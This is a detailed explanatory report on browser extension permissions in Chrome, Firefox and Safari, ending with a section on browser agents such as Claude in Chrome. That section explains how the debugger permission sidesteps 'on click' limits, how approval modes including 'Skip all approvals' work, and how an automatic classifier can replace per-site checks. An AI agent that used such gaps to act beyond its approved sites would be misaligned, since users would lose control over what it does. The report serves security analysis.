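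A list of blocked sites for each extension would be fairly easy to apply, because Chrome already removes sites that the user has blocked for all extensions and would need only one more subtraction. Dunk's objection is about whether people could understand the result, and there is some evidence that they already struggle. In *The new extensions menu is unwieldy due to overabundance of extraneous info*, a thread that woxxom (2025) started, the experienced extension developer Cuyler Stuwe could not tell whether the switch beside each extension turned it off everywhere or only on the current site. Dunk replied that the menu was based on extensive user research, but did not give the methods or detailed results, so outsiders can't judge how much confusion another option would add.

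The existing design may partly explain Stuwe's confusion. In Chromium's code, if an extension runs on specific sites and the user selects "on click" while visiting one of them, Chrome removes only that site from its list. If the extension runs on all sites, the same choice withholds its access everywhere. The new menu's switch probably uses this code, since a comment in the code describes restoring an extension's broad access when the user turns site access back on. If so, someone who turns Grammarly off on one site also stops it from running automatically on every other site.

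## How extensions ask for access while running

An extension that lacks access to a site can ask the user for it in two ways. `permissions.request()` opens a dialog box. `permissions.addHostAccessRequest()`, available from Chrome 133, shows a less intrusive message in the toolbar, but only for people who have the new extensions menu.

### Asking with a dialog

An extension can't use `permissions.request()` to ask for something its manifest doesn't mention. Google limits it to optional permissions and to required permissions that the user has withheld. The clipper's developer could delete `<all_urls>` from `host_permissions` and add this line instead:

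```json
"optional_host_permissions": ["https://*/*"]
```

The line grants no access by itself. It lets the clipper ask later for any secure site, including sites its developer has never heard of. A button in the clipper's popup for saving every recipe on a site could then run this code:

```js
button.addEventListener('click', async () => {
  const granted = await chrome.permissions.request({
    origins: ['https://recipes.example/*']
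  });
  if (granted) startSavingRecipes();
});
```

The extension has to make the request in response to a user gesture, here the click on the button. Chrome then shows its dialog, and returns `true` if the user agrees. Chrome ignores any path in the request, as it does for host permissions in the manifest.

Requiring a user gesture prevents extensions from opening the permission dialog at arbitrary times. It also means an extension can't open the dialog just because the user has arrived at a page where the extension would be useful.

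Chrome skips the dialog if the request adds no warnings beyond those the user has already accepted. Google's sample extension replaces the new tab page and can show the user's goal for the day. Showing the goal needs only the `storage` permission, which causes no warning. An extra feature that shows the user's most visited sites needs `topSites`, so Chrome shows the dialog.

Optional permissions let a developer explain a request when the user turns on the feature that needs it. Chrome also won't disable an extension when an update adds optional permissions. The drawbacks are that users see more prompts and the extension has to keep working if they refuse. A few permissions, including `debugger` and `proxy`, can't be optional, so an extension that ever needs one must require it from installation.

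### Getting a permission back without a prompt

An extension can give up an optional permission by calling `permissions.remove()`, and Google advises developers to do this when they no longer need the permission. Chrome keeps a record that the permission was granted, so it usually restores the permission without a dialog if the extension requests it again.

Removing a permission therefore gives little protection against someone who takes over the extension. The new owner can add code that requests the permission again the next time the user clicks a button in the extension.

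Before Chrome 130, `chrome://extensions` listed only active permissions, so users couldn't see these dormant permissions. In *PSA*, Dunk (2024) announced that the page would show every permission the user had ever granted the extension. Dunk said users should know about the dormant ones because an extension can regain them without further consent.

The first developer to reply asked whether `permissions.remove()` was now useless. Another, kg_17, proposed an option to revoke the grant completely, and preferred Firefox's practice of always asking again after a removal. Max Nikulin wanted checkboxes on the settings page so users could revoke optional permissions themselves.

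Jackie Han pointed out that the new display could confuse users of an extension that had switched from `<all_urls>` to `activeTab`. People who installed the clipper before its conversion, for example, would still see the warning about all websites, even though the new version can read only a tab they click in. The warning still describes a real risk, since a later version could regain the old access.

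Roberto Oneto was less keen on clearing old grants. Oneto had removed a server's address from an extension's required permissions and found that existing users' browsers still authorized it. Oneto worried that if Chrome cleared such grants, a developer who needed one again would risk having the extension disabled with a frightening message.

Dunk agreed that `permissions.remove()` should probably clear the granted set too, but warned that this could break existing extensions. In January 2025 Dunk described the current behaviour as intended and said the team was discussing a change. Google still tells developers on its reference page that a removed permission usually returns without a prompt.

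Another developer in the thread, Shashi kiran, was changing an extension's access to all secure sites from required to optional. Chrome showed existing users a dialog for each new site, but the extension could read the site even if they refused. Dunk suspected a bug, because Chrome shouldn't show a dialog for access the user has already granted. Fixing the bug would remove the misleading dialog, but the extension would still have its old access.

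A developer called Mythical 5th understood Google's advice to mean that an extension should give up the `tabs` permission immediately after each use. If `permissions.remove()` erased the grant, such an extension would show a dialog every time it needed the permission. Dunk replied that Google hadn't intended this, and that developers should remove a permission only when they are fairly certain they won't need it, for instance after a user turns off a feature.

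An extension that gives up access after each task has to ask again in Firefox before the next task, while in Chrome it can usually get the access back without asking.

### Asking quietly in the toolbar

A dialog is little help to someone who has withheld an extension's access and forgotten about it, because the extension can't open one without a user gesture and the user may see no reason to click. Chrome's developers took this problem to the WebExtensions Community Group, where browser makers and extension developers work out shared functions. In March 2024 the group accepted their proposal, which is on GitHub as *Add permissions.requestSiteAccess() API proposal* (2024). The proposal gives the example of a shopping extension whose user withheld access and later visits Amazon.

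Chrome eventually named the function `addHostAccessRequest`. It differs from the older method in several ways:

| | `permissions.request()` | `permissions.addHostAccessRequest()` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the extension can ask for | Sites and API permissions | The site open in a tab |
| User gesture | Required | Not required |
| What the user sees | A dialog | An "Allow" message beside the extensions icon |
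| What Chrome tells the extension | Whether the user agreed | Whether the request was valid |

An extension can also request access for a background tab, and the browser shows the request when the user switches to that tab. The extension can tell whether the user has agreed by listening for a separate event, which Chrome sends when the extension gains a permission.

Chrome's developers first tried showing a request for every extension whose access was withheld. People in their user research found this too noisy and not always helpful, but considered a request relevant when it offered them something of value, so Chromium's *[Extensions c2s] Show site access requests in menu iff they are added* limited the menu to requests that extensions had explicitly made.

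The proposal relies on developers to ask for access only when it matters. During the review on GitHub, a developer called fregante suggested listing preferred sites in the manifest instead, so that the browser could decide when to show a request. A supporter of the proposal replied that a shopping extension might download its list of shops and change it between updates. The later version of the proposal, in GitHub's *Update addSiteAccessRequest proposal to use addHostAccessRequest name* (2024), adds that most developers would probably copy their host permissions into such a list, so users would again see requests everywhere.

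One reviewer doubted that extensions could judge when a request for access was worthwhile. Without access, an extension may know a page's address and title but not its contents, so a shopping extension can't tell whether it has a coupon for the product on the page. The proposal's author accepted that the address and title were probably not enough, but replied that an extension without access had no better information.

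Another reviewer would have preferred a general way to draw attention to the extension's button, because the extension could then explain why it was requesting access. The author replied that some extensions, such as one that widens the comments in Google Docs, have no button, but admitted to having been torn between the two designs.

### The checkout example

Google illustrates the new function with an extension that wants access when its user reaches a shop's checkout page. Reorganized slightly, the code is:

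```js
const SHOP = 'https://example.com';

async function askAtCheckout(tabId, changes) {
  if (!changes.url) return;
  const page = new URL(changes.url);
  if (page.origin !== SHOP || page.pathname !== '/checkout') return;

  const allowed = await chrome.permissions.contains({
    origins: [SHOP + '/*']
  });
  if (!allowed && chrome.permissions.addHostAccessRequest) {
    chrome.permissions.addHostAccessRequest({ tabId });
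  }
}
chrome.tabs.onUpdated.addListener(askAtCheckout);
```

Chrome runs the code whenever a tab changes. If the tab has a new address, the code checks whether it is the shop's checkout page. If the extension already has access to the shop, the code stops. Otherwise it checks that this version of Chrome has the new function and adds a request to the tab.

An extension that watches for a checkout page needs the `tabs` permission, which lets it keep watching even after the user has restricted it to running on click.

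The request belongs to the tab, so the "Allow" message stays if the user moves from `https://example.com/checkout` to `https://example.com/help`. Chrome clears the request when the tab moves to a different origin, and the developer can withdraw it by calling `removeHostAccessRequest()`. The proposal also lets a developer supply an address pattern so that the browser shows the request only on matching pages.

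Users can dismiss a request, but the dismissal lasts only until the tab moves to another origin, according to Chromium's code for access requests (2024). The extension can then request access again on the next visit. Users can also stop an extension from showing any requests, and Chromium stores that choice separately for each extension.

Google also warns that Chrome "might throttle excessive requests", but doesn't specify a limit. The proposal mentions only that a browser could limit how often it shows a request that the user ignores. It treats excessive requests as an annoyance rather than an attack, because people can uninstall an extension that pesters them.

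### What "Allow" grants

According to Google's description of the new menu, clicking "Allow" on an extension's request grants it persistent access to the host. A request made on a shop's checkout page can therefore give the extension access to every page on the shop's host until the user withholds it again in the menu or on `chrome://extensions`.

It is less clear how long access lasts when a user grants it through the toolbar button. Google labels the button "Allow 1?", where the number presumably counts the extensions asking for access, and describes it as a faster way to grant "immediate access" without giving a duration. According to the proposal on GitHub, Chrome was considering a toolbar button that would grant persistent access to the site's origin. Chromium has a function that can give several extensions temporary access to a tab at once. This would suit a button that counts requests,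 but the function's code doesn't establish that the button uses it.

| What the user does | Access granted | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks the extension's own button | The current tab's origin | Until the tab moves to another origin or closes |
| Agrees to the `permissions.request()` dialog | The sites or functions requested | Until someone removes it, after which Chrome usually restores it without asking |
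| Clicks "Allow" in the new menu | The current host | Until the user withholds it |
| Clicks "Allow 1?" in the toolbar | The current site | Not stated by Google; persistent in the proposal |

Suppose someone has set a shopping extension to run on click. At a shop's checkout, the extension requests access to the site, and the person opens the menu and clicks "Allow" to get a coupon. Chrome stores this permission, though not the request, so when the person returns to the shop months later, the extension can read their order history and delivery address without another click.

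The extension may be unable to give this access back, because `permissions.remove()` works only on optional permissions. If the shop's site is listed in `host_permissions`, access to it is a required permission, and only the user can withhold it again.

Persistent access makes sense for the case the proposal describes, where someone restricted an extension, forgot about it, and may want it to work as it did before. Asking on every visit would bring back the frequent prompts that people disliked in Chrome's research. Persistent access makes less sense for someone who only wants a single coupon. That user would do better to ignore the request and click the extension's own button, which grants temporary access.

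The proposal also lets extensions that declare only `activeTab` request access. Their manifests list no sites for Chrome to grant permanently, so a user who agrees presumably gives them temporary access.

The proposal's section on abuse doesn't discuss mistaken clicks. Someone who took over an extension could make the request appear on a bank's website, where a single careless click on "Allow" in the menu would restore access the user had deliberately withheld.

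### Whether the new menu has reached users

The new menu lists extensions, each with a switch and a short description of its access to the current site, such as "ask on every visit". Dunk explained in woxxom's thread that the team wanted to make site access more visible because many users give extensions broad access without fully understanding the implications. The menu doesn't itself change what access extensions receive at installation. Several developers who tried it found it cluttered or confusing.

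Chrome's redesigned extensions menu has been in development for years. In July 2023, when people had to turn the menu on through an experimental setting, Dwivedi asked other developers about its "Allow" and "Dismiss" controls in *Chrome's Redesigned Extension Toolbar Menu* (2023). In January 2025, Google still planned to test the menu in Canary in the following months (*What's happening in Chrome Extensions, January 2025*, 2025).

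In February 2025 Dunk wrote that it would "be a while" before anyone saw the menu in the stable version of Chrome, which most people use. In July Dunk didn't think the number of people with the menu had changed significantly. When woxxom tested the menu again in November, it was still in Canary.

There is no sign that the menu reached general release in 2026. *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026), Google's summary of the year's biggest extension updates, doesn't mention it. In July, Chrome Story's *How to Control Which Sites Chrome Extensions Access* (2026) still directed ordinary users to the older right-click controls. In October, Pixel Magazine's *Chrome prepara mudança séria nas permissões das extensões* (2026) told readers they could restrict an extension only through its "Manage extension" settings.

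Google began releasing a redesigned main menu to desktop users in December 2026, with Chrome 158. *Google Chrome's three-dot menu revamp is here* (Oberoi, 2026) describes no changes to the extensions menu, so the new extensions menu has probably not reached ordinary users.

When the menu is off, Chrome ignores calls to `addHostAccessRequest()`. The check in the checkout example doesn't detect this, because the function has existed since Chrome 133 whether or not the menu is on. A developer who relies on that check alone could wait for an answer to a request the user never saw, so for now an extension also needs its own button that calls `permissions.request()`.

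## Default settings and whether people use the controls

Someone who installs the original web clipper and never opens its settings gives it permanent access to every site. Chrome has had controls that prevent this since version 70, but they help only people who find and use them. When Google announced the new extensions menu in 2024, it said Chrome would keep granting extensions all the hosts they request at installation, and that the menu would only make existing choices easier to find.

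The default matters because most people probably leave it alone. Suppose 5% of users change an extension's site access. The other 95% would give the extension standing access to everything it requested if the default were "on all sites", but only to tabs where they invoke it if the default were "on click". More people would change an "on click" default, though, because ad blockers wouldn't work automatically until they did.

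In *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure*, Shahriari and Ragan (2025) argue that software needs secure defaults because few people consistently take precautions. They give this as a reason for reviewing 101 papers, not as a finding from the review.

### The default Chrome planned

Google once intended extensions to start with "on click" access, as Simeon Vincent explained in the thread Carothers started. Howard (2020), in *A question about &lt;all_urls&gt; host permissions in MV3*, quoted a design document that would have barred extensions from requesting `<all_urls>`. In *Extensions platform vision*, Google told developers to expect optional host permissions in early 2021.

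By 2023 developers no longer knew what default to expect. Vincent (2023), in *Default host permission grants during installation*, asked Chrome's extensions team whether it now planned to keep "on all sites", and predicted that the choice would have a "massive impact" on grants. Google announced in 2024 that it would keep the default for the time being. It also mentioned that developers had often raised concerns about changing what extensions receive at installation, which may be one reason for the decision.

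### Firefox's stricter default and its reversal

Mozilla adopted a stricter default. Durand (2022) explained in *Intent to soft-ship* that Firefox would treat the host permissions in a Manifest V3 extension as optional and opt-in, so a newly installed extension had no automatic access to the sites in its manifest. A new toolbar button would let people grant and revoke access to a site "in the context of the task they are trying to accomplish".

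Developers found that users didn't understand this. In *please improve the way host permissions are requested and granted*, a developer described writing a small extension that ran a script on example.com. After installing it, the user had to grant access to that site separately, usually on the first visit, and the developer thought Firefox communicated this "terribly". In *[Blog post] Manifest V3 Updates*, another developer complained that the only sign of a waiting request was a tiny blue dot on the toolbar button. Users who noticed the dot still couldn't tell whether a click would grant access once or permanently.

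That developer was staying on Manifest V2 mainly for this reason. Firefox gave Manifest V2 extensions access to their requested hosts at installation and didn't let users revoke it, so the new format's stricter default gave developers a reason to keep using the old one. In March 2024, 92.8% of Firefox extensions still used Manifest V2 (Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024, *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*). Mozilla had no plans to drop the old format, so many developers may simply have had no reason to move.

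In a bug report, a Mozilla developer described a planned compromise, an installation screen where users would choose which hosts to grant. Firefox would tick the boxes in advance only for extensions that requested a few hosts, with the limit probably somewhere between six and ten. The clipper, which requests `<all_urls>`, would presumably have started without access.

In June 2024, Firefox 127 began asking users to grant all of an extension's requested hosts during installation. Mozilla's *Manifest V3 Updates* (2024) called the old arrangement "a major hurdle" for Manifest V3 extensions, citing feedback from users and developers. Users can still revoke the hosts later on Firefox's add-ons page. But if an update requests more hosts, Firefox doesn't show them to the user, according to Mozilla's developer reference page *host_permissions*.

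A stricter default wouldn't necessarily have stopped an attacker. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes tested cookie-stealing extensions in Firefox when it still required the separate grant. They thought the extra prompt would do little to stop an attack, because a malicious extension would probably imitate a legitimate service and the user would accept the prompt.

Mozilla has since used a strict default for a narrower kind of access. Until July 2026, a Firefox extension with `<all_urls>` could also read files on the user's computer that were open in the browser. Mozilla's *Firefox 153 WebExtensions API updates* (2026) announced a separate permission for local files, off by default even for extensions already installed, so those that need local files can't read them until the user turns it on. This default is probably easier to keep than the one Mozilla abandoned, since far fewer extensions need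 local files than websites.

### Safari's choices with time limits

Safari doesn't list an extension's hosts when someone installs it. According to Apple's *Managing Safari web extension permissions*, Safari shows a badge on the extension's button when the user visits a page where the extension lacks access. On a Mac, the user can click the button and grant access for a single use, for the day or for all websites, or deny it. Apple's *Adjusting website access permissions* gives a slightly different list: 24 hours on this website, always on this website, or always on all websites. Users can later set each site to Ask, Allow or Deny.

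| Browser | Site access at installation | If the user does nothing more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | Shows a warning and grants all requested hosts | The extension keeps access |
| Firefox before 127, Manifest V3 | Does not show or grant the hosts | The extension has no automatic access |
| Firefox 127 and later, Manifest V3 | Shows the hosts and asks the user to grant them | The extension keeps access |
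| Safari | Does not show the hosts | The extension waits for a grant |

Safari's one-day option falls between Chrome's temporary and permanent grants. A shopping extension could work all afternoon without repeated clicks, then lose its access even if the user forgets to revoke it. But a day is longer than most single tasks need, and the same list includes an option to allow all websites. Apple gives no figures for how often people choose each option.

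Since Safari 17, a site grant has applied across all of the user's profiles and in private browsing, which the user might not expect. Someone who keeps work and personal browsing in separate profiles therefore can't allow an extension on a site in only one profile.

Safari's prompt is also blunt. In *Permissions exposure and message changes*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that the prompt warned of access to passwords, phone numbers and credit cards on the site. The developer still saw this "a bit scary" warning after cutting the extension's manifest down to `activeTab`. The warning accurately described what a script can read on such a page, but the developer saw no benefit from requesting less access.

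### What extensions request

*A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) compared the permissions that Chrome extensions declared with those their background scripts used. Almost half declared more than they used. Most of these had only one or two extra permissions, which the researchers attributed to carelessness, but 192 had at least four.

For their 2024 study, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes collected the manifests of 119,152 Chrome and 37,631 Firefox extensions. They searched each manifest for patterns that cover every website, or every website using `http` or `https`, and reported that 35.2% contained one. (That total is lower than their separate figures of 35.3% for Chrome and 35.6% for Firefox. The counts in their table give about 35.4%.)

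This method measures what developers declare anywhere in the manifest, so it would count a clipper that lists `https://*/*` only as an optional permission and has never asked for it. It would miss an extension that lists hundreds of individual sites. It also can't establish whether broad access is excessive. Gesturefy, for example, lets people control Firefox with mouse gestures, so it has to run in every page to track the mouse. Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* praises its developer for explaining this to users.

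Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes also found that 54.8% of the 7,882 extensions using the cookies API had access to all websites, and so to every cookie in the browser. Websites use cookies to remember that someone has logged in. The researchers built an extension that sent cookies from their own test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook to a server. When they put those cookies into a fresh copy of Firefox, they got into the accounts without a password.

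Popular extensions request broad access more often than others. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Users’ Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to data on all websites. Even if popularity made no difference, most people would have an extension with broad access. Seetharam and colleagues write that a typical user installs eight to twelve extensions, and the chance that at least one of eight picked at random from the stores in 2024 declared broad access is about 97%.

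More recent counts are harder to interpret. Seetharam and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of more than 300,000 extensions in which 51% requested "overly permissive access", but they don't define the term. *Why Your Browser Extensions Could Be a Privacy Nightmare* (Kantra, 2025) reports a count by the news site Cybernews in which 86% of the top 100 Chrome extensions requested high-risk permissions at installation. That category probably includes API permissions as well as site access, and the sample contains only popular extensions, so the rise from 35% to 86% doesn't show a trend.

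Kantra also tells readers that they must accept all of an extension's permissions or not use it. That is true on Chrome's installation screen, but since 2018 Chrome users have been able to limit which sites an extension can access after they install it. If a consumer technology writer leaves this option out of an article about extension permissions, many readers probably don't know about it either.

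Mihajlija reports that 17% of the extensions created for the store in the year before Google's 2026 developer conference use AI, but doesn't break them down by the access they request. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audited ten popular AI search assistants for Chrome, including Merlin, with a million installations. The researchers chose these assistants partly because they have continued access to everything a user browses, so the sample can't show how common such access is among AI extensions.

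TinaMind, one of the ten, also shows the risk of standing access. Seetharam and colleagues list an earlier version of it as a malicious AI extension, and credit the discovery to the investigation of the Cyberhaven compromise. Attackers had probably hijacked TinaMind in the same way as Cyberhaven's extension.

It is less clear how many developers have moved to `activeTab`. Mozilla encourages them to, because a message about access to all websites can put people off installing an extension, while `activeTab` produces no message. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes didn't count it. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) included it in a crawl of 101,414 Chrome extensions, but the crawl dates from August and September 2022, before Chrome began disabling Manifest V2. No count from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

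### What people understand when they install an extension

Kariryaa and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large survey of what people know about extension permissions. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and analysed answers from 353 extension users. The participants were young (mean age 28) and well educated, and many had a background in computer science, so they probably understood extensions better than most people do.

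Only 34.8% of participants remembered ever seeing a permission dialog like Chrome's. Of those who did, 68% said it had influenced whether they installed the extension. Although 85% used an ad blocker, only about one in ten knew that an ad blocker could read their passwords; 40% said it could not, and the rest didn't know.

The researchers also tested whether the dialogs helped. Participants read descriptions of things an extension might do, such as replacing advertisements or storing the user's passwords on an outside server, and judged whether each was technically possible. They then saw a randomly chosen permission dialog from Chrome, Firefox or Safari and judged the same descriptions again. For five abilities that the permissions directly allowed, participants gained a point for each correct answer and lost a point for each wrong one, so scores could range from −5 to 5.

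| When participants answered | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Before seeing a dialog | 1.69 |
| After Safari's dialog | 1.29 |
| After Firefox's dialog | 2.16 |
| After Chrome's dialog | 2.60 |

Across all three browsers, 30% of participants still scored zero or lower after reading a dialog. Safari's dialog was the most specific because it named passwords and credit cards, but it seems to have drawn attention to those examples and away from everything else the same permission allowed.

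Even the improvement for Chrome and Firefox may overstate what people learned. All five abilities were real, so "yes" was always the correct answer. Participants who answered "yes" more often only because the dialog alarmed them would have scored higher without learning anything about permissions.

Studies of phones have found similar results. Kariryaa and colleagues cite work on Android by Felt and colleagues in which 17% of laboratory participants paid attention to permissions during installation. In an online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered questions about what the permissions meant.

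Kariryaa and colleagues recommend showing permissions when a user first opens a page where the extension would run, so that the user can see what is at stake. They did not test whether this timing improved people's decisions. Safari already shows its prompt at about that point.

### Whether people change site access

Neither Google nor anyone else appears to have published how many people change an extension's site access. The closest figure in the survey by Kariryaa and colleagues is that 59% of participants said they had taken no steps to keep their data safe with their extensions. The survey had no question specifically about site access, and participants who had taken steps might only have uninstalled an extension.

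The developers who argued about Chrome's new menu in 2025 therefore had little data to go on. One of them, woxxom, claimed that users need to adjust site access only 0.001% of the time they interact with extensions, which was evidently a guess. Another, Greg, described a habit that is probably common, which is to install an extension if it looks useful and trustworthy, uninstall it if it doesn't, and never adjust its access in between. Developers have experience with extensions, but they also have an interest in this argument. Greg acknowledged that his own extension benefited when users pinned it to the toolbar, which the new menu made harder.

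Alexei Miagkov objected to the whole approach. He argued people shown settings they don't want will dismiss them as fast as possible, and may accidentally grant access or block a site. In his view, users assume Google has vetted everything in the Chrome Web Store, yet the store features extensions that steal browsing data. He thought it "absurd" to expect people to protect themselves from such extensions with partial controls.

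Oliver Dunk had defended the menu earlier in the thread. Many users don't understand the broad access they grant, and the team hoped more visible controls would change their behaviour over time. He said user studies had often produced surprising results. For example, the team stopped grouping extensions by their access because people couldn't work out why an extension was in a particular group. Dunk accepted that people might behave differently outside the studies, and said the team was therefore releasing the menu cautiously and monitoring metrics. woxxom replied that Dunk had shared neither the methods of the research nor its results.

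If woxxom is right that few people use the controls, the reason may be that they don't want to manage site access or that they don't know they can. Google could help settle this by publishing how often people with the new menu restrict an extension, and how often they reverse the change soon afterwards. Research by Kariryaa and colleagues independently supports Dunk's claim that people don't understand broad access, but no published evidence supports his hope that a more visible menu will change what they do.

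Google's *What's new* describes an experiment, starting with Chrome 153, that pins an extension's icon to the toolbar by default. People would then need one less click to invoke an extension that uses `activeTab`, and would be more likely to see the badge that appears when Chrome has withheld an extension's access.

### Constraining developers instead

Others share Miagkov's view that the burden should not fall on users. An article from Georgia Tech (2024) describes Arcanum, a system for detecting extensions that take private data from web pages. In it, a researcher named Li said individual users may not know enough to work out what is happening, and wanted the research to reach organizations that can influence data collection. woxxom argued that any solution should be aimed at extension authors.

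Google tightened its rules for developers in 2026. Walton (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store policy updates* that extensions may collect user data only if strictly necessary for the single purpose they disclose. Developers must prominently disclose all data collection, even when closely related to that purpose, and must tell users if their practices change after installation. Google said it would begin enforcing the rules on 1 August.

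These rules apply whether or not users open a settings page. They limit what a developer may do with data but don't change what the extension can access. The clipper's developer could keep `<all_urls>` in the manifest but would not be allowed to use it to record which sites people visit. An attacker who took over the clipper would ignore the rule and still have access to every site. Seetharam and colleagues found the 154 malicious extensions in a store that already had a review process.

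*I have no idea how to make it safer*, an interview study of 21 extension developers, found that they often recognized the risks of their extensions but lacked the knowledge and resources to reduce them, and had too little incentive to try. A policy can strengthen the incentive, but honest developers may also need help learning how to replace `<all_urls>` with something narrower.

According to Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission*, developers must list in the manifest what data their extension collects or transmits, and Firefox shows the list at installation. This disclosure helps only if people read it. Mozilla's extension store now also tries to build some extensions from the source code their developers submit, and compares the result with the uploaded package. If the two match, reviewers don't have to check the build by hand, but they still have to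 judge whether the code is safe.

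## How browser agents are given access to sites

A web clipper needs access to one page each time its user clicks. A browser agent buying the ingredients for a recipe has to read the recipe on one site and fill a shopping cart on another, and it may visit several shops that its user couldn't have listed beforehand. With `activeTab`, the user would have to click again at every shop.

Two agents already in use control access to sites differently. Claude in Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic, adds its own permission system to Chrome's. Google's agent is part of Chrome, so the browser itself can limit which origins it reaches.

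### Why the "on click" setting doesn't restrain an agent extension

Claude in Chrome runs in a side panel that users open by clicking the extension's icon. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists 15 API permissions that the extension requires. They include `scripting`, for reading text on pages, and `alarms`, for running tasks at set times without a click from the user. The most powerful is `debugger`, which lets Claude click, type and take screenshots.

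The `debugger` permission lets an extension use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the commands that Chrome's tools use to inspect and test pages. According to Google's *chrome.debugger*, an extension attaches to a tab by its ID and can then change the page's DOM, debug its JavaScript and monitor its network traffic. It can also attach to frames from other origins, which `activeTab` excludes.

Setting Claude in Chrome to run "on click" withholds only host permissions, and Google doesn't list `debugger` among the functions the setting affects. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* says that `debugger` lets an extension "automate or debug any website" and that some of its DevTools commands can bypass host permissions. So the setting almost certainly doesn't stop an extension with `debugger` from reading or operating a page where the user hasn't clicked the extension. Chrome would still block the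 extension's ordinary scripts there, but the DevTools commands can do the same work.

Chromium's developers discussed this gap in a code review in June 2014. Devlin had proposed that the debugger check whether an extension had access to a tab before attaching to it. A reviewer, kalman, pointed out that this would break existing extensions, which had never needed host permissions to use the debugger. Devlin narrowed the change to protect only restricted pages, such as those of other extensions. kalman still disliked that the debugger "uses a different permissions mechanism than the rest of chrome", and had suggested that Manifest V3 could change this. Google's current reference page shows no sign that this happened.

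Chrome keeps some control. It shows a broad warning at installation and lets users cancel a debugging session. An extension also shouldn't be able to use `debugger` to operate Chrome's settings, so an agent can't use it to raise its own site access on `chrome://extensions`. But the agent's maker has to set any limit on which websites the agent operates. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers and advised particular caution with Claude in Chrome, because being an extension gives it unusually strong capabilities.

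### Approving sites and actions in Claude in Chrome

When a user opens the side panel, Claude takes screenshots of the active tab, and whatever is visible becomes part of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Users can let Claude see other tabs by dragging them into its tab group.

What happens next depends on the mode, which the user picks from a menu beside the chat box. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three:

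| Mode | Who reviews an action before it runs |
| --- | --- |
| Manually approve | The user |
| Automatically approve | An automated safety check, which can refer the action to the user |
| Skip all approvals | Nobody |

Manual approval works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the older, "classic" panel, Claude first drafts a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach to the task. For the recipe, the plan might list a cooking site and a supermarket's site. The user can click "Make changes" to ask for a different plan, or "Approve plan" to accept it. Once the plan is approved, Claude works on those sites without asking about every step, but it needs approval to use any other site.

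This is close to task-scoped access. The user sees the list of sites together with the task that needs them, and one decision covers the whole list. Anthropic's guide doesn't specify when the approval expires, though, so it may not end with the task.

The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, and has no plan for the user to approve. Claude may ask a question or two, then starts work and requests approval before each action. The user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". Max, Ultra and Team subscribers get this panel unless they switch back to the classic one, and Anthropic is extending it to Pro subscribers. An older version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* described plan approval as the way manual mode worked for everyone. Plan approval, the feature most like task-scoped access, is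 now available only in the classic panel, which Anthropic is replacing.

On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action. On these sites, the extension shows a prompt with its own choices, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds another when it controls the browser through the extension.

| What the user chooses | What it covers | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Allow this action" | One action | Until Claude has taken it |
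| Allow all actions on a site, in Claude Code | One site | For the session |
| "Always allow actions on this site" | One site | Until the user revokes it |

"Always allow" gives Claude standing access to a site. Anthropic recommends it only for sites the user completely trusts. The extension's settings page lists these sites, and users can revoke access there and see a history of permissions. Even on these sites, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization, such as letting another service into an account.

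In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings or permanently delete emails and files, and Anthropic prohibits it altogether from making purchases, creating accounts or following instructions it finds in emails and web pages. In the recipe example, Claude could fill the cart, but the user would have to pay.

It isn't clear how the rules about explicit permission fit with the "Skip all approvals" mode. Anthropic says that in that mode Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. If both statements are right, only Claude's training makes it stop before deleting someone's mail in that mode.

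Anthropic has loosened at least one of these rules. In a previous version of the guide, it prohibited permanent deletions outright. It may also have loosened its treatment of banking sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic blocked the agent from sensitive sites such as banks, but according to Anthropic's current safety page, Claude asks before opening financial sites. The page's only examples of blocked categories are adult and pirated content.

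Employers can set firmer limits. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can restrict Claude to an allowlist of approved sites and can also create a blocklist, which Anthropic says applies "regardless of other settings". In organizations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law, the extension is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy. This is the product's strictest default, and it doesn't depend on employees' choices at permission prompts.

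### When automatic approval replaces the site check

The Cowork side panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, compares each action with the user's original request. If the user asked for recipe ingredients and Claude is about to open their webmail, the classifier should block the action. Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to requesting approval for each step.

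According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, when the classifier approves a browser action on a site, the extension skips its own per-site check for that action. This doesn't apply to users whose permission rules deny Claude any site, so blocking even one site appears to keep the check in place. In the code editor VS Code, if a Claude Code session connected to the browser automatically at the start, Claude Code also asks before acting on a site the user hasn't allowed, even in automatic mode, until the user types `@browser`.

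Anthropic has not documented whether the same thing happens in the side panel. It has announced that the panel's automatic approval uses "the same mechanism" as Claude Code's, which suggests it does. But an Anthropic help page for administrators lists "per-site permission prompts before Claude acts on a new site" among the safeguards in Claude in Chrome, without an exception for any mode.

If the panel skips the check, most people who never change the mode will rarely be asked about sites. Anthropic's default relies on a model to judge each action, whereas the classic plan relied on a list that a person had read.

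### Anthropic's attack tests

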